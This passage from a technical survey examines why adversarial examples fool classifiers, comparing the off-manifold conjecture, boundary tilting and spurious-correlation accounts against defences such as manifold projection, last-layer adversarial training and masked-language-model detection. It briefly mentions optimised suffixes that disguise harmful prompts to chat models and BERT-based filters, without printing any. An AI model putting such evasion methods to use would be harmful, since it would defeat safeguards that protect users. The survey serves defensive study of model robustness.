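|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 128 | 3,072 | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 96.7% | 97.6% |

As Shamir and colleagues say, the perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the fitted surface on all three datasets. But they are less off-manifold than random noise would be on MNIST and ImageNet, and only slightly more off-manifold than noise on CIFAR10. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST may be unusual because a linear classifier can handle it.

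They offer two further measurements as support. The on-manifold component alone produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the perturbation's effect on the classifier's scores. Confining PGD to the surface multiplied the distance needed to change the answer by 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7, while confining it to off-manifold directions added at most 3%.

Both results follow almost entirely from the ratios already given. If the classifier's scores are roughly linear over such short distances and the perturbation follows the gradient, the on-manifold component's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length, about 7%, 3% and 3%. An attack confined to the surface must then go 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5 times as far, which is the ratio of the perturbation's length to its tangential part. These values are close enough to the measured results that the three measurements seem to reflect a single quantity, the angle between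 the gradient and the surface. A random gradient would make a similar angle.

The split seems to separate recognisable changes from unrecognisable ones, even if the baseline explains the proportions. When PGD changed an "8" into a "2" in their experiments, the on-manifold component darkened parts of the digit's two loops, as though opening them, while the off-manifold component was hard to interpret.

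Their fitted surface is also rather imprecise at this scale. They report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR10 image and its rebuilt version, but the adversarial perturbations are only about 0.3 long. The tangent directions come from the rebuilt image, which is about 26 times as far from the original as the adversarial image is. If the surface curves over that distance, the tangent directions at the original image could be quite different.

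Random directions are also an imperfect baseline for text. Trained token embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the difference between two of them is not a random direction. Random word swaps that match the attack's in number and kind are a better baseline. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) makes a similar comparison by replacing words with random synonyms at an attack's average replacement rate.

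In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) expect adversarial examples to be off-manifold more often at layers where the intrinsic dimension is small relative to the number of coordinates. Random displacements would follow the same pattern, so this pattern alone would not show that attacks favour off-manifold directions.

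### Principal components and projection error

To fit a flat surface to the contextual embeddings at a layer, one collects a vector from each training text and finds the direction in which the vectors vary most. One then finds the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components. Keeping the first $k$ as the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection error of a new vector $h$ is the length of

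$$h-UU^{\top}h.$$

Altinisik and colleagues first rescale the vectors to zero mean and unit variance. They then choose the smallest $k$ that keeps the summed error over the training texts within a tolerance $\gamma$, and define an adversarial example as off-manifold if its own error exceeds $\gamma$. In their experiments, they report the average projection error at each layer rather than the number of examples above a threshold.

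The method assumes that one flat surface fits all the data. If the data form a circle around the origin, two principal components reproduce every point perfectly, but they also give zero error at the centre, where there are no data. With only one component, most of the circle counts as off-manifold. A flat surface also extends forever, so a vector far from any natural text has no projection error if it lies on the surface. Altinisik and colleagues use this kind of approximation for measurement, but describe such approximations as overly simplistic when they discuss building one into training.

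The choice of position can also mislead. BERT places a special marker at the start of every text, and classifiers often use only the marker's vector from the final layer. A word swap affects the marker's vector gradually, through the layers that mix information between positions. Altinisik and colleagues use this delay to explain why the projection error in some of their models peaks shortly after the first layer. By the same reasoning, an error that rises through a model's early layers may partly reflect the edit reaching the measured position, rather than the text moving away from the manifold.

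### Estimating the dimension from two neighbours

The TwoNN method estimates the dimension $k$ from distances between data points, without assuming that the surface is flat. For each point, find the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and calculate $\mu=r_2/r_1$. Now imagine a small $k$-dimensional ball around the point that just reaches the second neighbour. If the data are evenly spread inside it, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that it lies within $1/\mu$ of the radius is the fraction of the volume there, which is $\mu^{-k}$. Writing $F(\mu)$ for the proportion of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$, we get

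$$1-F(\mu)=\mu^{-k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log\big(1-F(\mu)\big)=k\log\mu.$$

To estimate $k$, one sorts the ratios, plots the left side of the second equation against $\log\mu$, and takes the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin. In two dimensions, a quarter of the points should have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. In 50 dimensions, half of the points should have a ratio below 1.014, so the two distances are nearly equal and small errors in them greatly affect the estimate.

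*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), which introduced TwoNN, explains that using only two neighbours reduces the influence of uneven data. The density still has to be constant out to the second neighbour, as *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) notes. This condition is hard to meet when the data are sparse, because the second neighbour may be far away. The 2018 paper tested the method on curved and unevenly spread data up to dimension 20, well below the slope of about 53 that Robinson and colleagues found around one GPT-2 token by a different method. Hadfield found that TwoNN underestimates the dimension of artificial data whose true dimension is known.

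Underestimating the dimension would also distort the chance baseline. If a surface in BERT's space had a true dimension of 100 but TwoNN gave 50, the expected off-manifold share of a random direction would appear to be 93.5% instead of the correct 87.0%. An attack that was 90% off-manifold would then appear less off-manifold than chance, when it was in fact slightly more so.

The estimated dimension also depends on scale. Points in a sheet of paper appear to fill three dimensions at distances shorter than its thickness, but two at longer distances. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours. The resulting estimators are more robust to noise and can show how the estimated dimension changes with distance. For text, it would make sense to use a scale comparable to the length of the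 displacement caused by a word swap, since the dimension at much shorter distances may be irrelevant to the edit.

Even a perfect estimate of the dimension $k$ does not locate the manifold, so TwoNN cannot determine whether a particular vector is on it. Altinisik and colleagues therefore use TwoNN only to estimate $k$, and principal components to determine whether a vector is on the manifold.

### Searching for the nearest generated point

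A generative model can represent a curved surface and be used to measure distances to it. Nguyen and Luu trained a generator to turn random numbers into vectors resembling the contextual embeddings of natural texts, while training a second network to tell the generated vectors from real ones. After training, the generator's possible outputs represent the data manifold.

Nguyen and Luu assume that contextual embeddings form separate clusters, citing earlier studies. A continuous function of ordinary random numbers cannot produce separate clusters, because its outputs are always connected, so they give the generator an additional input that selects a cluster. To estimate how far a new text is from the manifold, the method first uses another network to choose the cluster to which the text's vector $t$ most likely belongs. It then draws random inputs, generates a vector from each, and keeps the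 vector $\hat t$ nearest to $t$. The estimated distance is $\|t-\hat t\|$.

Replacing the generator with one that could produce only a connected surface raised the average distance for film reviews from 3.12 to 3.71 with BERT and from 4.68 to 7.06 with XLNet, another language model. A connected surface also has to bridge the gaps between clusters, so a vector in a gap could count as on-manifold even though no natural text lies near it.

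The estimated distance also depends on how thorough the search is. Drawing too few candidates exaggerates the distance, even for natural text. Drawing more can only bring the nearest candidate closer, but a smaller distance is not necessarily a better estimate. Nguyen and Luu use $\hat t$ in place of $t$ as a defence, and found that too many candidates made it slightly less effective. Refining the candidates by gradient descent also reduced accuracy under attack, from 33.7% to between 26.5% and 33.1% depending on the step size. They suspect that a more thorough search reaches vectors that the generator would rarely produce and that lie off the true manifold. This explanation is reasonable, but they tested only the defence and did not check where the vectors lie.

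A generator may also fail to produce some kinds of natural text, in which case unusual but genuine reviews would appear off-manifold. Comparing adversarial texts with unseen natural ones helps if the natural ones are equally unusual in style and vocabulary. Distances from different models are not comparable, since the same procedure gave film reviews an average distance of 3.12 with BERT and 17.68 with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

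### Adding up the risks

Testing a classifier separately against on-manifold and off-manifold changes could miss most of its failures, even if the surface were known exactly. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about when this happens.

For a size limit $\epsilon$, the adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen input has a misclassified point within $\epsilon$ of it in any direction. The normal risk $R_{\text{nor}}(\epsilon)$ considers only steps perpendicular to the surface at that input. The in-manifold risk $R_{\text{in}}(\epsilon)$ considers only other points on the surface. The standard risk $R_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary error rate. For a two-class classifier with a continuous score and a decision boundary of no thickness, the theorem states that

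$$R_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon)\ \le\ R_{\text{std}}+R_{\text{nor}}(\epsilon)+R_{\text{in}}(2\epsilon)+R_{\text{near}}(\epsilon).$$

The last term, called the nearby-normal risk, covers inputs that pass both separate tests but have a neighbour on the surface that fails the normal test.

The proof takes an input $x$ on the manifold with a misclassified point $x'$ within $\epsilon$, and splits into cases by where $x'$ lies. If $x'$ is $x$ itself, the failure is an ordinary error. If $x'$ lies off the manifold in a normal direction from $x$, the failure counts towards the normal risk. Otherwise, let $x''$ be the point on the manifold nearest to $x'$. Since $x''$ is at least as close to $x'$ as $x$ is, it is within $2\epsilon$ of $x$. If the classifier is wrong at $x''$, the failure counts towards the in-manifold risk. If the classifier is right at $x''$, the failure counts towards the nearby-normal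 risk, because $x'$ is a misclassified point in a normal direction from $x''$.

The argument requires $x'$ to have a single nearest point on the surface, so the theorem holds only when $\epsilon$ is smaller than a limit $\Delta$ that depends on the surface's shape. A flat plane puts no limit on $\epsilon$, but for a circle of radius 1, $\Delta$ is 1 because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle.

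Zhang and colleagues give an example that shows the nearby-normal term is needed. The data lie on a line from 0 to 1 in a two-dimensional space, and every point has the same correct label. The classifier's boundary runs well above and below the line, except at $m$ dents, each $1/m^2$ wide, where it comes to within $\epsilon/2$. Moving along the line never causes an error, so the in-manifold risk is zero. Moving straight up causes an error only at a dent, and the dents cover $1/m$ of the line, so the normal risk is $1/m$. But if there are enough dents, a diagonal step shorter than $\epsilon$ can reach one from any point on the line, so the adversarial risk is 1.

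With 100 dents and $\epsilon=0.1$, the normal risk is 1%, but every input fails after a step of at most about 0.005 along the line and slightly more than 0.05 away from it. At least 99% of that step's squared length is off-manifold. The normal risk can therefore be small even when every input fails after an almost entirely off-manifold step, because the test allows no movement along the line.

Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that both separate risks can be zero while the adversarial risk is not. This overstates the example, in which the normal risk approaches zero but never reaches it. They also prove that if the normal risk is exactly zero, the nearby-normal term disappears and

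$$R_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon)\le R_{\text{std}}+R_{\text{in}}(2\epsilon).$$

The difference between 1% and exactly zero matters for anyone estimating these risks from a sample, because a test that finds no failures in the normal direction cannot rule out a few narrow dents.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues tested it on artificial data, including points on a circle divided into four arcs with alternating labels. For an ordinary classifier and $\epsilon=0.25$, the estimated adversarial risk was 31%, but the bound was 100%.

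The theorem also requires $\epsilon$ to be smaller than $\Delta$, which is a further difficulty for text. Suppose again that every token embedding lies on a sphere of radius $r$. Then $\Delta$ for the whole input is also $r$, however long the text is. Three swaps that each move a token by $0.63r$ move the whole input by $1.09r$, so under this assumption the theorem would not cover an attack that replaced three words with fairly close synonyms.

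## The view that adversarial texts leave the data manifold

Training adjusts a classifier only at its training examples. If these lie on a thin surface, the data manifold, training settles how the decision boundary (where the classifier switches between answers) divides that surface, but has much less influence on the boundary elsewhere. The off-manifold conjecture builds on this observation. It claims that adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold, and that models get them wrong because training never determined how the models behave there.

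The conjecture explains how a classifier can separate the classes well enough to be right about nearly all new images, even though almost every image it gets right has a near-identical neighbour that it gets wrong. This can happen if the classes are far apart along the surface while the decision boundary passes just above or below it.

### Boundary tilting

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) worked out this idea for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. In the toy model, the data manifold is the plane of the first two coordinates. Suppose one classifier gives each word the score $x_1-1$ and calls it positive if the score is above zero, and another does the same with the score $x_1-1+10x_3$. Every point on the plane has $x_3=0$, so the two classifiers agree on all the data and are equally accurate.

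The two boundaries differ greatly in robustness. The word "good", at $(2,1,0)$, is a distance of 1 from the first boundary but only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10, from the second. The shortest step from "good" across the second boundary has 99% of its squared length off the manifold.

Ordinary training would leave the weight of 10 on $x_3$ unchanged, because the gradient for a weight is proportional to the coordinate it multiplies, and $x_3$ is zero for every training example. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, would shrink it.

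In general, let $z$ be a direction in which the data hardly vary, and let $u$ be a direction perpendicular to it. Tanay and Griffin write the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest as $\cos\theta\,u+\sin\theta\,z$. Tilting the boundary means increasing $\theta$. If the data do not vary along $z$ at all, tilting from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ multiplies every example's distance from the boundary by

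$$\frac{\cos\theta'}{\cos\theta}$$

and moves none of them to the other side. As $\theta'$ approaches 90°, the distances shrink towards zero with no loss of accuracy.

Real data vary a little in every direction, so tilting does change some labels. For normally distributed data with variances $v_u$ and $v_z$ in the two directions, the share that changes is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_u}}\,\tan\theta'\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_u}}\,\tan\theta\right)\right].$$

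In Tanay and Griffin's example, the variance along $z$ is a millionth of the variance along $u$. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical example.

Tanay and Griffin presented tilting as a rival to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that many tiny changes add up because the input has so many coordinates. They objected that a linear classifier's score normally grows with the number of coordinates too, so the relative effect of the changes stays the same. To test this, they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. The perturbation needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so the typical change per pixel hardly differed.

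They also built a dataset on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise. Moving an image from the black class along the classifier's gradient turns its right half grey and then white, so it becomes a genuine member of the other class. Linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples, because the boundary also has to tilt.

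Some tilting is useful because a direction of low variance may still carry information about the correct label. A classifier that uses such a direction becomes more accurate but less robust. Tanay and Griffin distinguish this from tilting that does not improve accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting and which suitable regularisation can prevent. Only this second kind fits the idea that training left the boundary unconstrained.

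### The dimpled manifold

A linear analysis cannot predict how training will shape the curved decision boundaries of deep networks. In their dimpled manifold model, Shamir and colleagues propose that training first quickly moves the boundary close to the data manifold ("clinging"), then more slowly bends it slightly around the training examples ("dimpling").

If red and blue examples lie on a horizontal sheet and an untrained network's boundary is some way above part of it, the network gives every example under that part the same answer, say blue. Training pulls the boundary down at the red examples, since only those are wrongly classified. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, training pulls it up at the blue examples. All these corrections move the boundary towards the sheet, until it lies almost flat against the sheet and needs only shallow dimples to pass on the correct side of each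 example.

A steep score lets the dimples stay shallow. If the score changes by 100 for each unit of height, a boundary 0.01 below one example and 0.01 above its neighbour gives them scores of 1 and $-1$. An attacker therefore has to move an example only slightly more than 0.01 up or down to change the answer. Shamir and colleagues conclude that small adversarial perturbations are a by-product of what makes training easy. On this account, the perturbations look like noise because moving off the sheet does not turn one kind of natural image into another.

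Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. They couldn't see the boundary of a large network trained on the CIFAR10 photographs, so they measured the average distance from test images to it. The distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. This fits the model but is a weak test of it. Adversarial examples with small perturbations already imply that the boundary is close to the data, and a falling distance does not show that the boundary runs along the surface. The finding that adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the surface does not show this either, since random directions are also nearly perpendicular to it.

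The model does better at explaining an odd result that researchers at MIT published in 2019. They altered images of one class until a network classified them as another, then trained a new network on these images with the wrong labels. The new network still classified many unaltered images correctly. Suppose cats lie at height 0 and the first network's boundary passes at $-\epsilon$, with "cat" above it and "guacamole" below. The attack moves each cat to $-2\epsilon$, where it gets the label "guacamole". The second network's boundary must pass above these altered cats, and if its dimples are also $\epsilon$ deep, it passes at $-\epsilon$ again. The original cats at height 0 are still on the "cat" side. The explanation requires the two networks to have dimples of similar depth, which Shamir and colleagues illustrate with a diagram but do not measure.

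Both geometric accounts also predict that adversarial training will bring perturbations closer to the manifold. In the dimpled model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the gradient gains a larger on-manifold component and perturbations begin to resemble the target class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) proposes instead that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variance. In its experiments on images, training against stronger attacks left adversarial examples closer to their projections on the estimated manifold, which is consistent with both accounts.

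### Projecting texts back onto the manifold

Swapping a token cannot move a text a tiny distance perpendicular to the data manifold, so the evidence that adversarial texts leave the manifold in language models comes mostly from contextual embeddings, especially those of the final layer. By that layer, the model has combined the whole text into one vector, and a small classification layer divides the space into regions for different answers, much as in Tanay and Griffin's analysis.

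Nguyen and Luu used this vector in their *Textual Manifold-based Defense*. If adversarial texts fool the classifier because their vectors have left the manifold, moving the vectors back should restore the correct answer. The defence therefore replaces each text's vector with a nearby one from their cluster-selecting generator, an InfoGAN, and passes that to the classification layer.

An undefended BERT classified 92.2% of film reviews correctly, but only 2.3% under TextFooler's attack. With the defence, accuracy under attack rose to 44.2% and accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 92.2%. Under BERT-Attack, a similar search in which a language model suggests the replacement words, accuracy rose from 1.0% to 33.7%. RoBERTa improved more, from 1.0% to 66.8% under TextFooler. The benefit was smaller on short news items, where BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 27.9% to 50.0%.

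Part of the gain might come from the defence drawing its candidate vectors at random, which can give the same text slightly different scores each time. Attacks such as TextFooler choose words by comparing the model's scores before and after a change, and this variation could make those comparisons unreliable even if the projection itself did little.

However, the shape of the generated manifold mattered a great deal. When Nguyen and Luu replaced the InfoGAN with a generator that can only produce a connected surface, BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%, while its accuracy on unaltered reviews hardly changed. The connected generator also draws its candidates at random, so randomness alone cannot account for most of the gain. The connected generator was also not much worse than the InfoGAN at reproducing natural vectors.

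The difference is probably because the adversarial vectors lie in the gaps between clusters, where a connected surface can reproduce them nearly unchanged. The InfoGAN has to move each vector to a cluster, and if each cluster belongs mainly to one class, this amounts to classifying the text again with a different boundary.

### Do adversarial texts lie farther out?

Nguyen and Luu also tested the conjecture directly on film reviews by measuring the distance from each final-layer vector to the generated manifold. Reviews altered by BERT-Attack were clearly farther away than unaltered ones in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. As a control, they made random synonym swaps at the attack's average rate, and the distances were almost the same as for unaltered reviews. They concluded that substituting words does not by itself take a text off the manifold.

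The control matches the number of words changed but not which words change or what replaces them. BERT-Attack targets the words that most affect the classifier's answer, whereas a random swap in a film review will often change a word that has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film. The attack's replacements also come from a language model and need not be synonyms. Changing an important word will tend to move the final-layer vector farther, whether or not the classifier makes a mistake.

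The design of the test suggests a more serious difficulty, which Nguyen and Luu do not report. The comparison uses attacks that succeeded, and success means moving the vector across the boundary between two classes. Suppose that the vectors of negative reviews lie between $-6$ and $-4$ on a line, those of positive reviews lie between 4 and 6, and the boundary is at 0. An attack that replaces words one at a time and stops when the answer changes might leave a negative review at 0.5, which is 3.5 away from the nearest natural review. Random swaps that move a review from $-5$ to $-4.5$ leave it inside its cluster.

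The pattern that Nguyen and Luu found would appear whatever made the classifier respond wrongly to the new words. The cause could be an accidental correlation in the training data, for example, and the distance from the manifold would only be a result of the changed answer. The vectors would still be off the final-layer manifold, but this would describe the failure without explaining it.

Comparing adversarial reviews with natural ones that the classifier labels with the same confidence would help to separate the two possibilities. If natural reviews that are half praise and half complaint lie just as far out, the distance probably reflects closeness to the boundary. One could also measure how far adversarial vectors move away from the line joining the clusters, because a vector can cross the boundary without leaving that line.

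### Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

Nguyen and Luu did not test the intermediate layers. Altinisik and colleagues examined these in BERT and RoBERTa, three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna and Mistral 7B) and three image classifiers. In BERT and RoBERTa, the ratio of intrinsic dimension to the number of coordinates fell from the early layers to the late ones, while the projection error of adversarial texts rose. The chat models and image classifiers showed broadly the opposite trends.

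Altinisik and colleagues use these trends to explain a difference between images and text. Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, whereas it makes BERT-like models only a little more robust and doesn't change their accuracy or slightly improves it. Developers normally perturb the first layer. According to Altinisik and colleagues, most of these perturbations are off-manifold in an image classifier but on-manifold in BERT. They also say that off-manifold training examples improve robustness, while on-manifold ones improve accuracy.

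Altinisik and colleagues measured the projection errors for language models on real text. They altered the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa with TextFooler and added optimised suffixes to the chat models' prompts, using PGD only for images. But the curves show the average error for adversarial inputs and not for unaltered ones, so readers can't tell how much of the error the attack caused.

For the chat models, Altinisik and colleagues measured the vector of the last token, which may belong to the suffix when one is attached. In an early layer, this vector still depends heavily on the token itself, and suffixes often end in tokens that rarely end a natural text. The high error in the early layers may therefore reflect an unusual final token more than a displacement of the original prompt. They also estimated the manifold from ordinary prompts, whereas the attacked prompts were harmful requests,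 which might lie some way off the manifold even without a suffix.

In SMAAT, Altinisik and colleagues apply adversarial training at the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension because they expect more of the perturbations there to be off-manifold. This is the last layer in BERT and RoBERTa. The training perturbations are continuous and need not match any text, but the tests use real word substitutions. The table gives BERT's accuracy averaged over three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS, another synonym-based search).

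| Training or defence | News items | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| FreeLB++ (perturbs the first layer) | 47.1% | 32.6% | 10.6% |
| Nguyen and Luu's projection | 58.4% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| SMAAT (perturbs the last layer) | 73.5% | 67.4% | 75.9% |

With SMAAT, accuracy on unaltered Yelp reviews was 97.0%, the same as with ordinary training. It also helped BERT-like filters detect harmful prompts disguised with suffixes. BERT's detection rate rose from 0% to 100% on one small test set, but only from 26.4% to 51.6% on a larger and more varied one.

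The method freezes every layer before the one it perturbs. In BERT, only the classification layer changes, so a given altered review produces the same final-layer vector before and after the training. If the gains are real, those vectors must have already contained enough information for the right answer, and the original boundary must have been badly placed relative to them. Boundary tilting would predict this, and it is probably the best evidence for the geometric view in text.

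These results may overstate the gains. The three attacks choose words by tracking changes in the model's confidence, so a new classification layer whose confidence barely changed would obstruct the search even if its boundary were no better. AdvGLUE avoids this problem because it is a benchmark of ready-made adversarial texts. On four of its datasets, SMAAT raised BERT's average accuracy from 39.5% to 45.1%, and FreeLB++ reached 42.5%. The advantage of perturbing the last layer is much smaller here than in the table, though the tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable.

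It is also unclear whether the last layer is a good place to perturb because of its low intrinsic dimension. Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT with perturbations at eight different depths, and robustness on Yelp rose steadily with depth. Intrinsic dimension falls with depth, but the perturbed vectors also get closer to the layer that produces the answer, which could be a simpler explanation. However, perturbing the last layer brought almost no gain over ordinary training in Llama 2 7B or an image classifier, whose last layers do not have the lowest intrinsic dimension. This comparison favours their intrinsic-dimension theory, although the models differ in many other ways. They did not check whether the training perturbations were off-manifold.

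### Detecting adversarial texts with a masked language model

A masked language model is trained to fill in words missing from ordinary text, so its predictions partly reflect what natural text looks like. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, used one to detect attacks without estimating a distance. Their detector hides each word in turn, uses the model to generate three replacements, and runs the classifier on every reconstructed text. A 43-word news item therefore needs 129 classifications. The detector's score is the share of reconstructions for which the classifier gives its original answer, and a low score marks the text as adversarial.

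In their terms, hiding a word pushes the text off the manifold and filling the gap brings it back. A natural text ends up roughly where it started, so it keeps its label, whereas an adversarial text moves from off the manifold onto it and often changes label. With BERT as the classifier and TextFooler as the attack on news items, the detector correctly identified 98.3% of a balanced set of natural and adversarial texts. Its accuracy was 93.8% against an attack that makes spelling changes.

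The score measures how stable the label is, and stability may be low simply because a text is close to the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high detection rate for TextFooler to its texts ending up near this boundary, where hiding a word easily undoes the attack. Natural texts near the boundary might get low scores too. The tests may have included few of these, because the natural texts were picked at random from the test set, and a good classifier is probably confident about most of that set.

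Some detectors in the same tests use no model of natural text. One, which measures how strongly the classifier's scores react to each word, was right 97.0% of the time in the setting where the masked model was right 98.3% of the time. Another, which swaps rare words for more common synonyms and checks whether the output changes, achieved 87.8%. The masked model had a larger advantage over the first of these detectors on film reviews altered by TextFooler, with a smaller relative of BERT called ALBERT as the classifier. There it was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 87.3%. Restoring plausible words therefore seems to improve detection in some settings, but the amount varies.

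Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found that many of the hidden words contribute little to detection. Their faster version uses the classifier's gradient to choose which words to hide, and they report that it detects attacks at least as well. Most of the signal therefore comes from the few words that most affect the classifier's answer, as we would expect if the detector mainly measures how close a text is to the decision boundary. Awkwardly replacing a word that barely affects the classifier may make a sentence just as unnatural, but it will hardly change the detector's score.

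## The view that adversarial texts are ordinary inputs the model gets wrong

Kuleshov and colleagues fooled a classifier by changing two words in a restaurant review. The reviewer had called a burrito "garbage" and said that a rival restaurant, Roberto's, was better. Replacing "garbage" with "junk" and "Roberto" with "Enrico" lowered the classifier's confidence that the review was negative from 90% to 18%. People often call bad food junk, and the rival's name doesn't affect whether the review is negative, so the edited review is as natural as the original. If the data manifold contains natural text, both versions lie on it, and the classifier gets the edited one wrong.

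### Adversarial examples as test errors

An adversarial example on the data manifold could have appeared in the test set, so misclassifying it is an ordinary error. A classifier that made no errors on natural inputs would have no adversarial examples of this kind.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested this idea on images in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). They confirmed the off-manifold conjecture's claim that standard attacks leave the manifold. But they also found adversarial examples on the manifold, even when they had to approximate it with a generative network. Robustness to these on-manifold examples was closely related to generalisation (accuracy on new images), and training on these examples improved generalisation. The link was weaker for standard attacks, where better generalisation, for instance from more training data, did not reduce robustness.

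A classifier with a low error rate can still have many on-manifold adversarial examples. Suppose natural inputs vary along 50 directions, with a standard normal distribution in each, so two random inputs are typically about 10 apart. If the classifier is wrong about 1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, wherever the errors are. Better generalisation helps only slowly, since reducing the error rate to 0.1% increases this distance only to 3.09.

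In text, the counterpart of an on-manifold adversarial example is a fluent rewording that keeps its correct label but changes the model's answer.

### Words that match a class by chance

Kuleshov and colleagues trace such errors to spurious correlations between tokens and classes. With a large vocabulary and a limited training set, some words will occur more often in one class by chance, and a classifier will treat them as evidence for that class.

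Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, illustrates this. It scores each word by the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in positive training texts to its frequency in negative ones, then adds up the scores. If the classes are equally common, it labels a text positive when the total is above zero.

Suppose the positive and negative training reviews contain 100,000 words each, and reviewers of both kinds use "certainly" and "definitely" once each in every 10,000 words. Each word should then appear about 10 times per class, but by chance the counts might be as follows.

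| Word | Count in positive reviews | Count in negative reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| certainly | 8 | 12 | −0.41 |
| definitely | 15 | 7 | 0.76 |
| bland | 10 | 20 | −0.69 |

If the other words score zero, "the soup was certainly bland" scores −1.10 and gets a negative label. Changing "certainly" to "definitely" raises the total to 0.07, and the label becomes positive.

Scores like these are not rare. For a word with the same true frequency $p$ in both classes, and $N$ training words per class, the score is roughly normal with mean zero and variance

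$$\sigma^2=\frac{2}{N}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right).$$

Among $V$ such words, the expected number with a score above $\gamma$ is

$$V\left(1-\Phi(\gamma/\sigma)\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.45. Among 5,000 equally frequent words, about 220 would score at least as high as "definitely", and about as many would score at least that far below zero. Kuleshov and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form with a standard deviation half as large. It is valid but very cautious, and guarantees fewer than two such words here.

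Attackers can also choose among synonyms. Suppose a classifier is 82% confident in a negative label (a total score of −1.5), and the text has ten uninformative words with five synonyms each. Three swaps that each gain 0.5 would change the label. Under the same assumptions about frequency, a formula from the paper gives a 99.8% chance that three such swaps exist. The formula treats the gains from a word's five synonyms as independent, but all five depend on the score of the word they replace. Accounting for this lowers the chance to about 95%.

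Ten times as much training text would reduce $\sigma$ to 0.14, and almost none of the 5,000 words would then score as high as 0.76. But the extra text would also bring in new words that occur only about 10 times per class, and these would have the same problem.

This account overlaps with boundary tilting. Naive Bayes represents a text by its word counts, and the count of a rare word hardly varies across the training texts. A large accidental weight on that count tilts the boundary along a direction of low variance, the kind of tilt that Tanay and Griffin attribute to overfitting. The off-manifold conjecture also requires the edited input to be unlike natural ones, so it doesn't cover "the soup was definitely bland", which is a natural sentence.

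### Is chance the main cause?

Kuleshov and colleagues attacked four classifiers by replacing about 10% of the words in each text with near-synonyms. On Yelp reviews, the classifiers' accuracy was as follows.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Random replacements | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 88.0% | 86.8% | 44.5% |
| LSTM (a network that reads words in order) | 94.7% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Word-level convolutional network | 94.2% | 94.7% | 34.5% |
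| Character-level convolutional network | 94.9% | 93.1% | 49.8% |

Naive Bayes has no embedding table or hidden layers, so a displaced contextual embedding cannot explain its errors. Those errors are good evidence that word swaps can fool a classifier without the geometry that the off-manifold conjecture describes.

It is weaker evidence that the correlations are accidental. The Yelp training set has about 560,000 reviews. At 100 words per review, a word used once in 100,000 words would appear about 280 times in each class. The standard deviation of its score would be 0.085, so it would be very unlikely to get a large score by chance. Chance should matter more for the classifiers trained on just 5,300 news articles, but they were not consistently easier to fool.

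Accidental correlations also come from the training data, so classifiers trained on the same reviews should learn the same ones. Yet the LSTM correctly classified about 81% of reviews altered to fool Naive Bayes, compared with 33% of those altered to fool the LSTM itself. Shared correlations may explain some of the failures, but apparently not most.

Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that some misleading correlations are real. Spam may mention dogs more often than other email does, and "awfully" can describe both a great deal and a bad one. More data would not remove these correlations. A classifier that relies on them will be right about most texts and wrong about natural texts that break the pattern.

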